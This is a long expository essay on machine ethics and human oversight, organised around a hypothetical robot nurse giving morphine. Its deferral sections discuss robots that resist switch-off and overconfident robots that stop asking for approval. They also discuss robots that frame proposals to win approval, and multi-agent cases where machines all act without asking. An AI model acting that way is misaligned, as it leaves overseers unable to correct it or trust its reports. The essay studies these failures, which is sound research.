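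An artificial moral advisor leaves the choice to a human, which avoids many objections to artificial moral agents. *Implementing a Cognitively Grounded Artificial Moral Advisor* describes a major shift in research from autonomous agents towards advisors.

### Whether machines need moral competence

Scheutz and others argue that machines will face moral situations when no human is available, so engineers should give them moral competence. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins reject this argument and the other reasons machine ethicists commonly give. The table lists their objections alongside replies by the philosopher Formosa and the computer scientist Ryan.

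| Reason for building artificial moral agents | Van Wynsberghe and Robbins | Formosa and Ryan |
|---|---|---|
| They are inevitable | A machine can work in a hospital without having a moral role | Some machines, such as self-driving cars, must act before any human can |
| They would prevent harm | Ordinary safety features do this, like the guard on a lawnmower | Safety features can't settle whose safety comes first |
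| Complex machines are unpredictable | Limit where they work, as with AlphaGo, which only plays Go | Keeping self-driving cars off ordinary roads could cost lives |
| The public would trust them | Nobody can expect both trust and unpredictability from a machine | Moral competence could raise trust or lower it, depending on the machine's use |
| They could refuse immoral orders | It is often unclear which orders are immoral | A machine that can't consider the question does no better |
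| They would reason better than people | There is no agreed standard for "better" | In an emergency, explicit reasoning can beat instinct |
| Building them teaches people about morality | Human morality depends heavily on emotion and circumstance | One program extracted a principle of medical ethics that nobody had stated |

One disagreement that is hard to settle concerns immoral orders. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins argue that designers can't tell in advance which uses of a machine are wrong. They use the case of a woman who has had a few drinks at home when her partner becomes violent. She runs to her car, but its breathalyser detects alcohol and the engine won't start. Formosa and Ryan reply that this car is a simple machine with a fixed rule, and that one able to consider her reasons might let her escape. But a drunk driver could also claim to be fleeing, and the car would have to decide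 whether to believe him.

The disagreement over safety matters most for the robot nurse. Formosa and Ryan describe three situations in which a safe machine isn't enough: doing nothing may allow harm, two people's safety may conflict, or safety may conflict with another value, as when a patient refuses her medicine. Even then, they think the machine needs moral competence only if handing the decision to a human would be impossible, too slow or otherwise inappropriate. The morphine case meets both conditions when the wireless link is down, while a toaster meets neither.

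Their simplest example of a moral machine is a car that counts the pedestrians in each lane and swerves towards the smaller group. But the engineer who wrote that rule made the moral choice, and the car only counts. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins could accept the same car as a safe machine with a controversial setting. Both sides can agree that someone must decide whose safety comes first, but they still disagree about whether a machine should ever work that out itself.

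*Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents* (Poulsen, Byford and colleagues, 2019) collects separate replies from eight contributors, who often disagree with each other. Poulsen denies that moral machines are inevitable but thinks a worldwide shortage of caregivers will make them necessary. He would let a care robot adapt its moral choices to each patient's values, within set limits, but wouldn't give a surgical robot the same freedom because a change of plan could injure the patient. Susan and Michael Anderson, who build ethical decision programs, would keep humans in the loop wherever people disagree about the ethics. Winfield studies moral machines as a scientific question and doubts that using them in the real world is wise.

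Fossa, another contributor, may give the best answer to the distinction between working in a moral situation and having a moral role. If a task requires moral agency when a person does it, automating the whole task hands the moral part to the machine too. A hospital that automates a night nurse's entire job therefore can't claim that the robot has no moral role. To keep the moral part for a human, it has to automate less of the job.

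Misselhorn argues that moral machines are inevitable only if people decide to use autonomous machines in places that require moral decisions, so people should debate that decision first. She finds van Wynsberghe and Robbins's proposed moratorium on selling moral machines reasonable but thinks it leaves gaps. A company could sell a car that makes moral choices without advertising that it does, or hide the choice in a technical setting that protects passengers by shifting risk onto cyclists.

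### Rules and reasons

Many objections to moral machines would disappear if engineers built better machines. In *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons*, Purves, Jenkins and Strawser (2015) looked for objections to autonomous weapons that would remain even then. According to Philosophical Disquisitions' *Should We Stop Killer Robots?* (2015), they thought earlier critics had relied too much on the shortcomings of present technology.

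One objection to trusting machine moral judgment is that good moral judgment doesn't reduce to rules, while a machine can only follow rules, so no machine can have good moral judgment. The first premise has support from rival schools of philosophy. Mill, a utilitarian, accepted that every rule of conduct has exceptions, and Ross thought a person could only study a situation as fully as possible and then form a considered opinion.

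The second premise looks weaker than it did in 2015. Formosa and Ryan compare morality to the board game Go. Nobody can write down the rules for playing Go like an expert, yet machines learned to do it. A machine might similarly learn from many examples of good moral judgment without anyone stating what the examples have in common. A trained program still follows mathematical rules, but this doesn't support the objection, because the premise about morality concerns only moral rules that a philosopher could write down.

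Misselhorn argues that the behavior of systems that learn from examples is hard to predict and explain, and she would confine them to laboratories. Her chapter appeared in October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, which people soon began asking for moral advice. A hospital faces a trade-off between a robot whose written rules it can inspect but which will mishandle exceptions, and one that has learned to handle exceptions in ways nobody can fully explain.

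The other objection grants that machines might judge as well as people:

1. Someone who makes a life-or-death decision should act for the right reasons.
2. A machine can't act for reasons, because nothing matters to it.
3. So there is a strong moral reason not to give machines such decisions, even if they decide as well as people do.

Purves and colleagues support the first premise by imagining a racist soldier who joins the army because he wants to kill people of a certain race, but who obeys the laws of war. Most people would object to sending him to fight, although his conduct is no worse than any other soldier's. Purves and colleagues compare machines to a sociopathic soldier, who has no hatred but doesn't respond to moral considerations at all.

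These examples are less clear than they seem. Part of the unease about the racist soldier probably comes from a suspicion that he will commit a crime when nobody is watching, which is hard to set aside even though the example rules it out. The right reasons could also belong to the person who programs a machine rather than to the machine itself, as when a doctor programs a pump to relieve a patient's pain. Purves and colleagues would say that a fully autonomous weapon differs because it chooses whom to kill, but they allow that better results could outweigh their objection. For example, they accept that a landmine able to recognise civilians might be better than one that kills anybody who steps on it.

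Other philosophers have tried to explain the unease differently. In *Robots and Respect*, Sparrow (2016) concedes that the case for autonomous targeting is stronger than critics have admitted, but still thinks something is wrong with the practice. Formosa and Ryan summarise his worry as disrespect for the enemy's humanity. In the later *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants*, Skerker, Purves and Jenkins acknowledge that critics have struggled to explain why it should matter morally whether a machine or a human kills a soldier.

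### Machines can't answer for what they do

Someone who decides how much pain a patient must bear owes her an explanation and should accept blame if the decision was careless. A machine can't feel guilt, lose a licence or apologise sincerely, so according to this argument it shouldn't make the decision.

Susan and Michael Anderson, in Poulsen and colleagues, treat the same fact as an advantage, because blame then goes to the people who designed and built the machine. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* suggests that robots which sometimes make mistakes should at least recognise human blame and respond to it appropriately. A robot that changed its behaviour after a complaint would be safer for the next patient. But the patient it had already harmed might want someone to admit wronging her, which a software adjustment doesn't do. If the Andersons are right, she can get that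 admission from a person, provided someone has worked out beforehand who that should be.

### Asking a machine and asking a friend

People already rely on each other's moral judgment. If the doctor isn't sure whether to allow another dose, she might phone a wise colleague and follow the colleague's advice to allow it without thinking further. It isn't obvious that following the robot's recommendation would be any worse.

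Much of the help people seek from others in moral matters is factual. Giubilini and Savulescu borrow an example from the philosopher Peter Singer, in which someone deciding whether eating meat is wrong would want to know how much animals can suffer, how farms treat them, how a vegetarian diet affects health, and whether the world would have more food without meat. Getting these facts from a reliable program is no stranger than getting them from a book. It is harder to justify letting someone else weigh the facts and accepting their verdict.

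The philosopher Alison Hills argues that deferring to someone else's moral judgment has a drawback even when the adviser is human. A woman who relies entirely on a trustworthy friend's word that eating meat is wrong may be right, but she doesn't understand why. She can't justify her diet to anyone else or work out whether eating eggs is wrong too. The doctor has the same problem whether she defers to her colleague or to the robot, so this can't be what makes deferring to a machine special.

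Trusting a machine differs from trusting a colleague in two ways, though. The doctor has watched her colleague make decisions for years, and people who have judged well in the past usually continue to do so. A machine with an equally good record may still fail on a case that any nurse would find easy. The doctor can also ask her colleague for his reasons, and his answer will usually have something to do with how he reached his view, whereas a machine's explanation may be plausible without describing what produced its verdict.

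Relying on a robot also differs from trusting a person. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins cite the view that people feel betrayed when someone they trust lets them down, but only disappointed when an object does. On that view, the doctor can rely on the robot but can't trust it. Formosa and Ryan disagree because people do blame robots and may feel let down by them. But feeling betrayed by a robot doesn't show that it owed anyone loyalty.

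A hospital could reduce some of these differences by publishing the robot's record over thousands of cases, a longer record than anyone has for a friend. Relying on a machine's verdict therefore doesn't seem wrong in principle if relying on a friend's is acceptable. But the doctor needs more evidence about the robot than about a friend, because much of what she knows about people doesn't help her predict what the robot will do.

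### Losing moral skill

The philosopher Shannon Vallor warned in 2015 that people who hand moral work to machines may lose the skill to do it themselves, because they acquire that skill through practice. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins add a reason to care about this loss even if the machines decide well. Aristotle thought that gaining moral understanding through practice was part of a good life, so a person who never practised would miss something valuable.

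Formosa and Ryan take the worry seriously but think it would be perverse to refuse better decisions just so that people could keep making worse ones. They add that people could still practise in friendships, elections and their own lives, as well as in virtual environments. These are good answers for moral skill in general but weaker ones for a particular job, because being a good friend doesn't teach a doctor how to weigh pain against the risk to breathing. Simulated cases might teach her that, if they were realistic enough and the hospital gave her time to do them.

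Vallor's argument is a prediction about people, and philosophers on both sides debate it with reasoning more than measurements. The argument resembles Bainbridge's point about operators who lose their manual skills. If moral skill declines in the same way, the doctor will gradually get worse at spotting the robot's bad recommendations.

Misselhorn raises a deeper worry that more practice wouldn't remove. On one reading of Kant, morality is an activity that free agents share by making claims on each other and giving reasons. A machine can't take part, so delegating even one moral decision to it would damage that shared activity. This argument may be too broad, because it would also count against the waiting-list formulas that hospitals already use. Those formulas can't give reasons to anyone, but patients who object take their complaints to the people who chose them. The worry is stronger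 when nobody is available to hear the complaint.

### Decisions kept for humans

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, argued in *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976) that computers ought not to do some things even if they can. He had in mind work such as a judge's or a psychiatrist's, which he thought required wisdom and an understanding of human life. Moor replied in a 1979 essay that people should usually decide whether to rely on a computer by looking at how competent it is. But he thought people should never let a computer choose basic goals and values.

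Moor's exception is narrower than Weizenbaum's, but it covers part of the morphine case. Predicting how a dose will affect breathing is a matter of competence, but deciding how much risk to accept for pain relief is partly a choice of values. Under Moor's rule, the robot could apply a decision the patient or hospital had already made about that risk, but it couldn't make the decision itself.

Misselhorn gives three conditions that moral machines should meet:

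- They should promote human autonomy and not interfere with it.
- They should not make decisions about the life and death of humans.
- Humans must always take responsibility for what the machines do, in a substantial sense.

Her example of an acceptable machine is a care system for people who can make their own decisions but are too frail to live at home without help. It would learn whether each user cares more about privacy or avoiding health risks, and adjust its reminders and monitoring to match. She describes it as an extension of the user's moral agency. She adds that nobody should have to accept care from a robot, and that the system must not leave its users lonely.

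The second condition makes more sense if it covers only decisions that involve weighing a life against something else, such as another person's life or relief from pain. An implanted defibrillator detects a dangerous heart rhythm and delivers a shock without asking anyone, and few people would want it to wait for permission. This is a life-or-death decision in a sense, but it doesn't involve weighing the patient's life against anything she values much. The narrower condition would still keep the robot nurse from deciding on a risky dose.

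The conditions can also conflict. A patient who has thought it over might want the robot to decide at night, because she would rather take a small risk of dying than wait in agony for a doctor. Respecting her autonomy would mean letting the robot decide, which the second condition forbids. A standing order that she and the doctor agreed on might resolve the conflict.

### What a human check would answer

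Many hospitals would respond to all these objections by having a doctor approve each dose, which would address some of them much better than others.

| Objection | Would a doctor's approval answer it? |
|---|---|
| The machine makes strange mistakes | Yes, if she can recognise them |
| Copies of the machine repeat one error | Partly, because doctors differ, but they may all be seeing the same misleading data |
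| Moral judgment doesn't reduce to rules | Yes, if she is free to make exceptions |
| Machines can't act for the right reasons | Yes, if she decides for reasons of her own |
| Machines can't answer for their decisions | Yes, if she had a real chance to decide otherwise |
| People disagree about which values to build in | No, because those values affect what the machine recommends and may affect what she sees |
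| People lose moral skill | No, unless she works through cases herself |
| Some decisions should never be a machine's | Only if her approval means that she made the decision |

Whether a doctor's approval works as a check nearly always depends on what she does before giving it. Misselhorn shares Fitts and colleagues' doubt that people make good monitors. She also asks whether an operator can rationally doubt a machine when all her information about the situation comes from it. If the machine has passed extensive quality tests, the operator may reasonably think her doubts are more likely to be wrong than its recommendation.

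A doctor who approves for that reason isn't necessarily lazy or careless, since accepting the robot's recommendation may be best for the patient if the robot has been right more often than she has. But then the robot's judgment decides the dose, and the objections about reasons and reserved decisions apply almost as much as they would without her.

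## When a machine should hand a decision to a human

A robot nurse makes little use of its own abilities if it asks the doctor about every dose, and no use of the doctor's if it never asks. Computer scientists use "deferral" to mean a machine handing a decision to a human, and they have tried to work out mathematically when it is worthwhile.

### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, wanted to know why a machine would ever let someone switch it off. A machine with a fixed goal has a reason to prevent this, since it can't reach the goal once it is off. They analysed a game between one human and one robot, in which the robot is considering an action, such as giving a dose of morphine. The robot moves first and has three options:

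- act at once, without giving the human a chance to stop it
- ask, by telling the human what it proposes and waiting while she either allows the action or switches the robot off
- switch itself off

The action has some value to the human, U, which is positive if the action is good for her and negative if it is bad. Switching off counts as zero. The human knows U but can't write it down for the robot, which has only a probability for each value U might have. Its designers have built it to get the human as much value as possible, so the two share an aim. The robot's incentive to ask is

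Δ = E[π(U)U] − max{E[U], 0}

E is the average over the values U might have, each weighted by the probability the robot gives it. π(U) is the probability that the human allows an action worth U. E[π(U)U] is the expected value of asking, since the robot achieves U if she allows the action and zero if she stops it. E[U] is the expected value of acting at once, and max{E[U], 0} is the value of the better option between acting at once and switching off. When Δ is positive, asking is the best of the three options.

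If a human allows every good action and stops every bad one, asking her is never worse for the robot than acting or switching itself off, and it is strictly better if the robot is unsure whether the action is good or bad (Theorem 1 of the paper). She stops only bad actions, so the robot loses nothing by obeying her. If the robot is certain of the action's utility, U, asking is optimal only if the human is perfectly rational (Corollary 1). Even then the robot gains nothing, because it already knows what she will say.

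These results depend on a link between the human's answer and U. If she answered at random, the robot would learn nothing about U from being stopped, and asking her could never beat the better of acting and switching off.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues illustrate human error with a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone. The car has little doubt about what it should do, and the toddler could hardly recognise a problem with its driving, let alone respond sensibly. They think offering the toddler an off switch would be irresponsible. Few people would disagree, but the same mathematics applies to an adult whom the robot rates as unreliable. A robot might rate a doctor as unreliable because she often overrules it, whether or not she is right.

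Designers can give a robot more incentive to ask by making it less certain. But a robot that is less certain than its evidence warrants produces less value for its user, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that this loss grows with the number of actions the robot can choose from.

### When checking pays

Some invented numbers show how much depends on the overseer. Suppose a dose is worth +10 with probability 0.7 and −20 with probability 0.3. Giving it without asking is worth

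0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1

A perfect overseer would allow every good dose and stop every bad one, so asking her is worth 0.7 × 10 = 7. A more realistic doctor might allow 90 percent of good doses and stop 60 percent of bad ones. Asking her is worth

0.7 × 0.9 × 10 − 0.3 × 0.4 × 20 = 3.9

The table also includes a doctor who stops very few bad doses and a better robot, whose proposals are bad only 5 percent of the time.

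| Bad proposals | Good doses allowed | Bad doses stopped | Value of acting | Value of asking | Δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 100% | 100% | 1 | 7 | 6 |
| 30% | 90% | 60% | 1 | 3.9 | 2.9 |
| 30% | 90% | 10% | 1 | 0.9 | −0.1 |
| 5% | 90% | 60% | 8.5 | 8.15 | −0.35 |

A general rule follows from the same arithmetic. Let p be the probability that the dose is good, G the size of the benefit if it is, and B the size of the harm if it isn't. Let g be the share of good doses the doctor allows and c the share of bad ones she stops. Then

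Value of asking = pgG − (1 − p)(1 − c)B

Value of acting = pG − (1 − p)B

Difference = (1 − p)cB − p(1 − g)G

The first term of the difference is the harm the doctor prevents, and the second is the good she blocks. Checking is worthwhile when the first exceeds the second. When the robot is often wrong, the doctor who stops 60 percent of bad doses prevents 3.6 units of harm and blocks 0.7 units of good. With the better robot, she prevents only 0.6 units of harm and blocks 0.95 units of good.

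Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues showed in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (2017) that five numbers like these are enough for any beliefs the robot might have and any pattern of human error. The rule follows from the proof of their main theorem, although the comparison they give after it contains a small error. The rule applies when acting is better than doing nothing. If the dose would do more harm than good on average, the alternative to asking is to withhold it, and asking is better when the doctor would let through more good than harm.

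The last row of the table matters most for the proposal to have humans check machines. The doctor is as skilled as before, but the robot has improved, so her checking now does more harm than good. With these numbers, this happens once fewer than about 8 percent of the robot's proposals are bad. For her checking to help when 5 percent are bad, she would have to stop more than 95 percent of the bad doses or cut the share of good doses she blocks from 10 percent to about 6 percent.

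The robot can also ask the doctor about only some patients. Suppose one patient in seven has a 30 percent risk of a bad dose and the rest have a 1 percent risk, which makes about 5 percent overall. Asking only about the high-risk patients is worth about 8.9 per patient, compared with 8.5 for never asking and 8.1 for always asking. The same doctor is useful again, provided the robot can tell which patients are high-risk.

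### Learning to defer

Programs that decline to answer when their confidence is low have existed for decades. The usual method sets a fixed penalty for declining, whoever takes over the case. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, pointed out that this ignores how good that person is. They give the example of a program that detects melanoma but does badly on a type without pigment. The program should still diagnose that type, even with low confidence, if the doctor is worse at it. It should also hand over cases of another illness that the doctor knows well, even when its own confidence is fairly high. They called their method learning to defer, because the program learns from past cases when the human is likely to do better.

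Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, derived the ideal rule for tasks where every mistake counts equally:

Defer if P(the human is right) ≥ P(the machine's best answer is right)

Both probabilities are for the case at hand, given what the machine can observe about it. To approximate the rule, Mozannar and Sontag added "defer" to the program's list of possible answers. Training rewards the program for answering correctly and for deferring on cases the human got right, so it can concentrate on the cases the human finds hard. This helps most when the program is too simple, or has too little data, to do well on every case.

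Mozannar and Sontag tested the method on small pictures of ten kinds of things, such as cats and horses. Fifty people had labelled each picture, and the researchers simulated a typical person by drawing from those labels. The simulated person was right 95.2 percent of the time. When the program and the simulated person shared the work, they were right 96.3 percent of the time. The program labelled about half of the pictures itself and got 99.2 percent of those right. This is a small example of complementarity, in which a human and a machine together do better than either alone.

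Madras and colleagues came closer to a moral decision by predicting which criminal defendants would reoffend. They simulated a judge who was less accurate overall than the program and less reliable with younger defendants. The best combination of judge and program still outperformed either alone, because the program sent the judge more of the older defendants. But Madras and colleagues gave the simulated judge an unrealistic advantage by giving it data on which defendants later committed violent crimes. Real judges don't know this when they set bail, so the experiment shows that the method can exploit a human's strengths, but not that real judges have strengths this large.

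Sharing the work can also make a system less fair. Mozannar and Sontag had a program and a simulated moderator look for hate speech and offensive language in tweets. The program alone flagged harmless tweets in African-American English about 23 percentage points more often than other harmless tweets, and the moderator alone flagged them 3 points more often. When the system gave each tweet to whichever of the two seemed more confident, the gap rose to 45 points. Their own method did not do significantly better on this measure. A hospital that tested its robot and its doctors separately for bias could therefore miss a bias that arises from how it divides patients between them.

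Researchers have since extended the method. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026), for example, adapts it to a changing set of experts. But learning to defer, like the off-switch game, relies on assumptions that may not hold in a hospital.

### What a question tells the overseer

In the off-switch game, the human knows how good the action is, but in practice the doctor and the robot each know things the other doesn't. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, studied this situation using the example of a software assistant that helps a user delete files. Only the user knows whether her computer runs the old or the new operating system, and only the assistant knows which one its code is written for. Code for the new system crashes a computer running the old one, while code for the old system merely fails on the new one.

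The expected payoff is 1 if the assistant always asks before running the code, and 1.75 if it runs old code without asking and asks only about new code. So the assistant sometimes does best by not asking, even when the human is perfectly rational and shares its aims. Garber and colleagues also found cases in which the assistant should ask a better-informed human less often.

Under the better policy, the user can infer from the question that the code is new. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (Tong, 2026) describes a case where the human misses such a signal. A warehouse robot detects that a shelf bracket has partly collapsed and that its planned grab would topple the stack. The operator can't see this. She thinks there is a 30 percent chance of a hazard, and she values a safe retrieval at 430 and a hazardous one at −840, so she expects an average gain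 of 49 and would approve the grab if asked. Because asking carries a penalty and wouldn't change the outcome, the robot doesn't ask, and the stack falls into the aisle. If she understood that the robot asks only when it has found a hazard, she would stop it when it asked.

Tong suggests making a machine's questions credible, or rare enough to be informative. Hospital approval rules often make them routine instead. If a robot nurse has to request approval for every dose, its request for a dangerous one looks the same as the rest. The hospital could fix this by having the robot flag doses when its confidence is low, but the doctor might then stop reading the other requests.

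### Machines that misjudge themselves

A robot can't ask a human about a doubt it doesn't have. Suppose a certain dose has a 30 percent chance of being bad, but the robot puts the chance at 5 percent. It values acting at 8.5 and asking at 8.15, so it gives the dose. With the correct probability, acting would be worth 1 and asking 3.9. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn that an overconfident robot will be hard to correct. In this example, the robot's mistake about the dose also removes its reason to ask.

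Learning to defer has the same weakness. The program estimates its own accuracy and the human's from past cases, and those estimates may be wrong for a patient unlike any of them. Mozannar and Sontag add that the human may have information the program lacks. The program then has to estimate when that information matters without seeing it. A robot that doesn't record fear, for instance, can't call the doctor because a patient is frightened. A partial remedy is to send the doctor a random sample of the cases in which the robot has high confidence, to show how often that confidence is misplaced.

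Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, turned this into a general objection. (In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, or CIRL, the framework behind the off-switch game, a robot learns what a human values by interacting with her.) The first version of an advanced system may contain errors, so people need to be able to correct it despite them. But in the off-switch game, the robot accepts correction only because its probabilities and its model of human values are sound. An error in either could make it ignore the person trying to fix the error. Carey would prefer a guarantee that depends on less, such as one small module that engineers have verified. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) likewise treats the shutdown command as an emergency stop whose value doesn't depend on the robot's task. A separate dose-limiting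 program follows the same principle, since it works even when the robot is confidently wrong.

The robot in the game also has no aims of its own. If a manufacturer had trained the robot nurse partly to reduce calls to doctors, it might ask too rarely, or describe its proposals in whatever way gets them approved fastest. Theorem 1 doesn't cover such a robot, or several robots at once. Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond study the case of several robots in *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*. If each machine expects another to act without asking, it does worse by waiting, and machines that would each have asked if alone may all go ahead.

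### The cost of asking

The original game has no penalty for asking, but in practice asking takes up a doctor's time, and patients suffer while they wait. In *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile*, Freedman and Gleave (2022) found that small changes to the game, such as adding a penalty for feedback, letting the human sometimes err, or repeating the game, can produce robots that no longer accept correction. In the worked example, asking the realistic doctor gained 2.9 units. If the interruption and delay together did more than 2.9 units of harm, the robot would do better to act without asking.

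When the wireless link is down, asking means leaving the patient in pain until morning. That is worth 0 and giving the dose is worth 1, so under the formula the robot should medicate without approval. Many hospitals would reasonably find that alarming, since the 1 is the robot's own estimate and the approval rule exists partly because such estimates can be wrong. In the off-switch game, the robot asks only because asking is useful, so a hospital that wants a doctor's approval to be binding has to add a separate rule.

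Whether the robot should defer also depends on how many questions the doctor gets. Mozannar and Sontag allow for this by letting the designer limit the share of cases that go to the expert. But their method and that of Madras and colleagues both rely on a single measurement of the human's accuracy. A doctor might catch 60 percent of errors with five requests a night and a much smaller share with fifty, and experiments can estimate these rates. If the robot learned how accurate she was when she handled every patient, and now sends her only the hard cases, its estimate may soon be out of date because she is losing practice, as Bainbridge argued operators do.

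### Disagreement is not missing information

The off-switch game treats U as a fact that one person knows and the robot has yet to learn. In the morphine case, it isn't clear whose U that would be. The patient may accept a 5 percent risk of dying for a night without pain, while the doctor may think 1 percent is too much. They could agree on every probability and still give the robot different answers about the dose, without either having missed a fact. The hospital could average the two values, but deciding how much weight to give each person is another moral decision.

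Even one person may not have a single U. A patient may refuse more morphine in the afternoon because she wants to be awake for her daughter's visit, then beg for it at three in the morning. The robot can't work out which preference is her real one by collecting more data about her choices, because the data include both.

Learning to defer has a similar problem, because it needs a correct answer for every past case. Court records can show whether a defendant reoffended, but they can't show whether a judge should have jailed someone with a 30 percent chance of reoffending, because that is a moral question. A hospital might use the majority view of its senior doctors as the correct answer. If one doctor cared more about pain relief than her colleagues did, the robot would then treat her moral disagreements with them as errors and learn to send her fewer cases.

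These methods therefore best suit the factual parts of a moral decision, such as predicting what a dose will do to a patient's breathing. Where people disagree about values, a hospital needs some other reason for choosing who decides. Susan and Michael Anderson would keep a human involved in such cases, but that could be the doctor or the patient, and the patient's claim to decide doesn't depend on being right more often. Under the formula, a robot that could predict her choice with certainty would gain nothing by asking her, though she might still reasonably want to be asked.

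## Who answers for a shared decision

Suppose the wireless link is working again. The robot nurse proposes a dose of morphine, the doctor approves it from her phone, and the patient stops breathing. The staff revive her, and her family asks who made the decision. The doctor approved the dose without opening the record the robot used to calculate it. A hospital committee bought the robot and wrote the approval rule, and a manufacturer trained the software. Everyone involved can point to someone else who contributed.

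An injured patient's family may want compensation, an explanation, or someone to blame. Compensation is the easiest to arrange, because an insurer can pay even if no one did anything wrong. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which covers products put on the market after 9 December 2026, treats software as a product, so a patient injured by a defective program can claim against its maker without proving that the maker was careless. Explanation and blame are harder, because they require a person who was morally responsible.

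### Influence and knowledge

Most philosophers think people are responsible for a harm only if they had enough influence over what happened and knew enough about what they were doing. Few people would blame a nurse who injects the wrong drug because the pharmacy mislabelled the vial, since she controlled the injection but didn't know the drug was wrong. A colleague who notices the mistake from across the ward, too late to shout, can't prevent it.

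Ignorance doesn't always excuse people. A nurse who never reads labels doesn't know what is in a vial, but she is responsible for not knowing. A hospital that buys a robot without asking how often it makes mistakes is responsible for not knowing that, too.

Machines weaken both people's influence over a decision and their knowledge of what will happen. A doctor with two seconds to stop a dose can influence it in theory but hardly in practice. If a program has learned from examples, even its designers may not be able to predict what it will do with a new patient. *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (Anews, 2026) explains that the operator of an autonomous weapon may not know exactly which target it will strike, or when and where.

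When the work is shared, it is also possible that neither the engineer nor the doctor knows enough alone to prevent the harm, though together they might. The doctor knows the patient but not how the software arrived at its dose, and the engineer, who knows how the software was built, has never met the patient.

### The responsibility gap

The philosopher Andreas Matthias named the resulting problem in *The responsibility gap* (2004). The maker of an ordinary machine answers for its behaviour because the maker determined it, and the operator answers for using the machine properly. But if a machine keeps learning after the sale, its behaviour depends partly on experiences that neither the maker nor the operator chose or could foresee. Matthias concluded that nobody then has enough control to fairly be held responsible for the harm it causes. He thought society would have to either give up such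 machines, which he considered unrealistic, or accept a gap that traditional ideas of responsibility can't fill.

Robert Sparrow applied a similar argument to war in *Killer Robots* (2007). He imagined an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who have surrendered. Its programmers may have warned the army that it could choose the wrong targets. The officer who sent it out didn't choose this target. Punishing the aircraft would be pointless, since it can't suffer. Sparrow thought fighting a war justly requires someone to be responsible for the deaths, so he concluded that using such a weapon would be unethical. He compared the weapon to a child soldier, who acts too independently for a commander to control but isn't mature enough to bear the blame.

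Both arguments depend on the machine being too independent for people to be responsible for what it does, but not independent enough to be responsible itself. A morphine pump with a fixed limit doesn't fit that description, because a clinician chose the limit and knows what it does. A robot nurse built on a language model comes closer, especially if the manufacturer updates the model every few months.

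### Replies to the gap

One argument against a responsibility gap is that people can answer for the earlier decision to use the robot. A hospital may not be able to predict what a robot will do with a particular patient, but it can know that the robot is unpredictable. If it lets the robot give morphine anyway, it risks other people's lives and should answer for that, just as someone who lets a dangerous dog run loose should answer for the risk even without knowing which neighbour it will bite.

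This covers only careless hospitals. Suppose the hospital tested the robot on 10,000 cases, found that it made fewer mistakes than doctors, and told patients about the remaining risk. If the robot then harms someone, perhaps nobody is to blame, as when a patient has a rare reaction to a properly tested drug. Whether that would be a problem is disputed, and the philosopher Peter Königs took up the question in *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps: What is the problem?* (2022). Baum and colleagues report that others think the real task is to close a "control gap" by building machines whose risks are morally acceptable, instead of finding someone to blame afterwards. That would protect future patients better, but it wouldn't give the harmed patient's family an explanation.

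Miller (2025), in *Robots, institutional roles and joint action*, bases another reply on what it means for people to act together. Two men who lift a piano onto a truck act jointly because they share the aim of getting it there, each does his part on the understanding that the other will do his, and both know all this. A robot could lift one end, but it has no aim of its own because people programmed that function into it. Miller therefore calls what the man and the robot do together a "joint doing", a looser kind of cooperation.

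Miller also distinguishes organisational roles from institutional ones. He thinks a robot might fill an organisational role, such as moving furniture around a warehouse. Doctors and police officers have institutional roles. These carry rights and duties, many of them moral, which come partly from the good the institution exists to provide, such as health or security. A robot can perform some of a doctor's tasks, but it can't recognise a duty or justify its conduct to an authority. So Miller concludes that only a robot's operators, designers and owners can be accountable for what it does.

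His account also helps describe organisations. In his example of a cybersecurity department, one team detects attacks, another responds to them, and a third repairs the weakness the attackers used. The members of each team act jointly, and the three teams' actions form a larger joint action. A hospital's use of a robot nurse has a similar structure. Engineers build the robot, a committee decides how the ward may use it, and doctors and nurses work with it. If the morphine dose results from all these people's actions, it isn't surprising that no single person controlled it.

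Miller limits his argument to existing robots, and some of it already looks dated. He says robots can only do specialised tasks governed by precise rules, which doesn't describe today's language models well. His conclusion about accountability doesn't depend on that claim, because a model can't owe a patient a justification, even though it might write a better one than most doctors would.

A more serious problem is that even if only humans can answer for a robot, there may be no human who fairly can. Matthias could accept everything Miller says and still find a responsibility gap. Miller's account is most useful for suggesting that we look at the duties doctors, engineers and managers had before anything went wrong.

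### The moral crumple zone

In practice, somebody usually gets the blame whether or not they deserve it. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argued that when an automated system fails, the nearest human operator can take the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent. This protects the technology and the company behind it, much as a car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a collision. Her examples include the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the crash of Air France Flight 447, after which public attention focused more on the operators' errors than on how automation had shaped what they could see and do.

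The doctor could easily become a crumple zone. The robot's log records her name and the time she approved the dose. It probably doesn't record that she had answered 30 other requests that night, that her phone showed the dose but not the patient's breathing, or that her manager had complained about slow replies. An investigator who relies on the log will see that she approved the dose but probably won't learn about these circumstances.

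Elish worries that the wrong person will be held responsible, while Matthias worries that nobody can be. Both problems can arise when influence and knowledge are spread among many people, because there may be nobody who clearly deserves the blame, and the person whose name is on the form is the easiest to accuse. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, warn that badly designed oversight can make people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the ability to prevent it. A hospital or manufacturer may still want such oversight, because an approval button costs little and shifts blame away from the organization.

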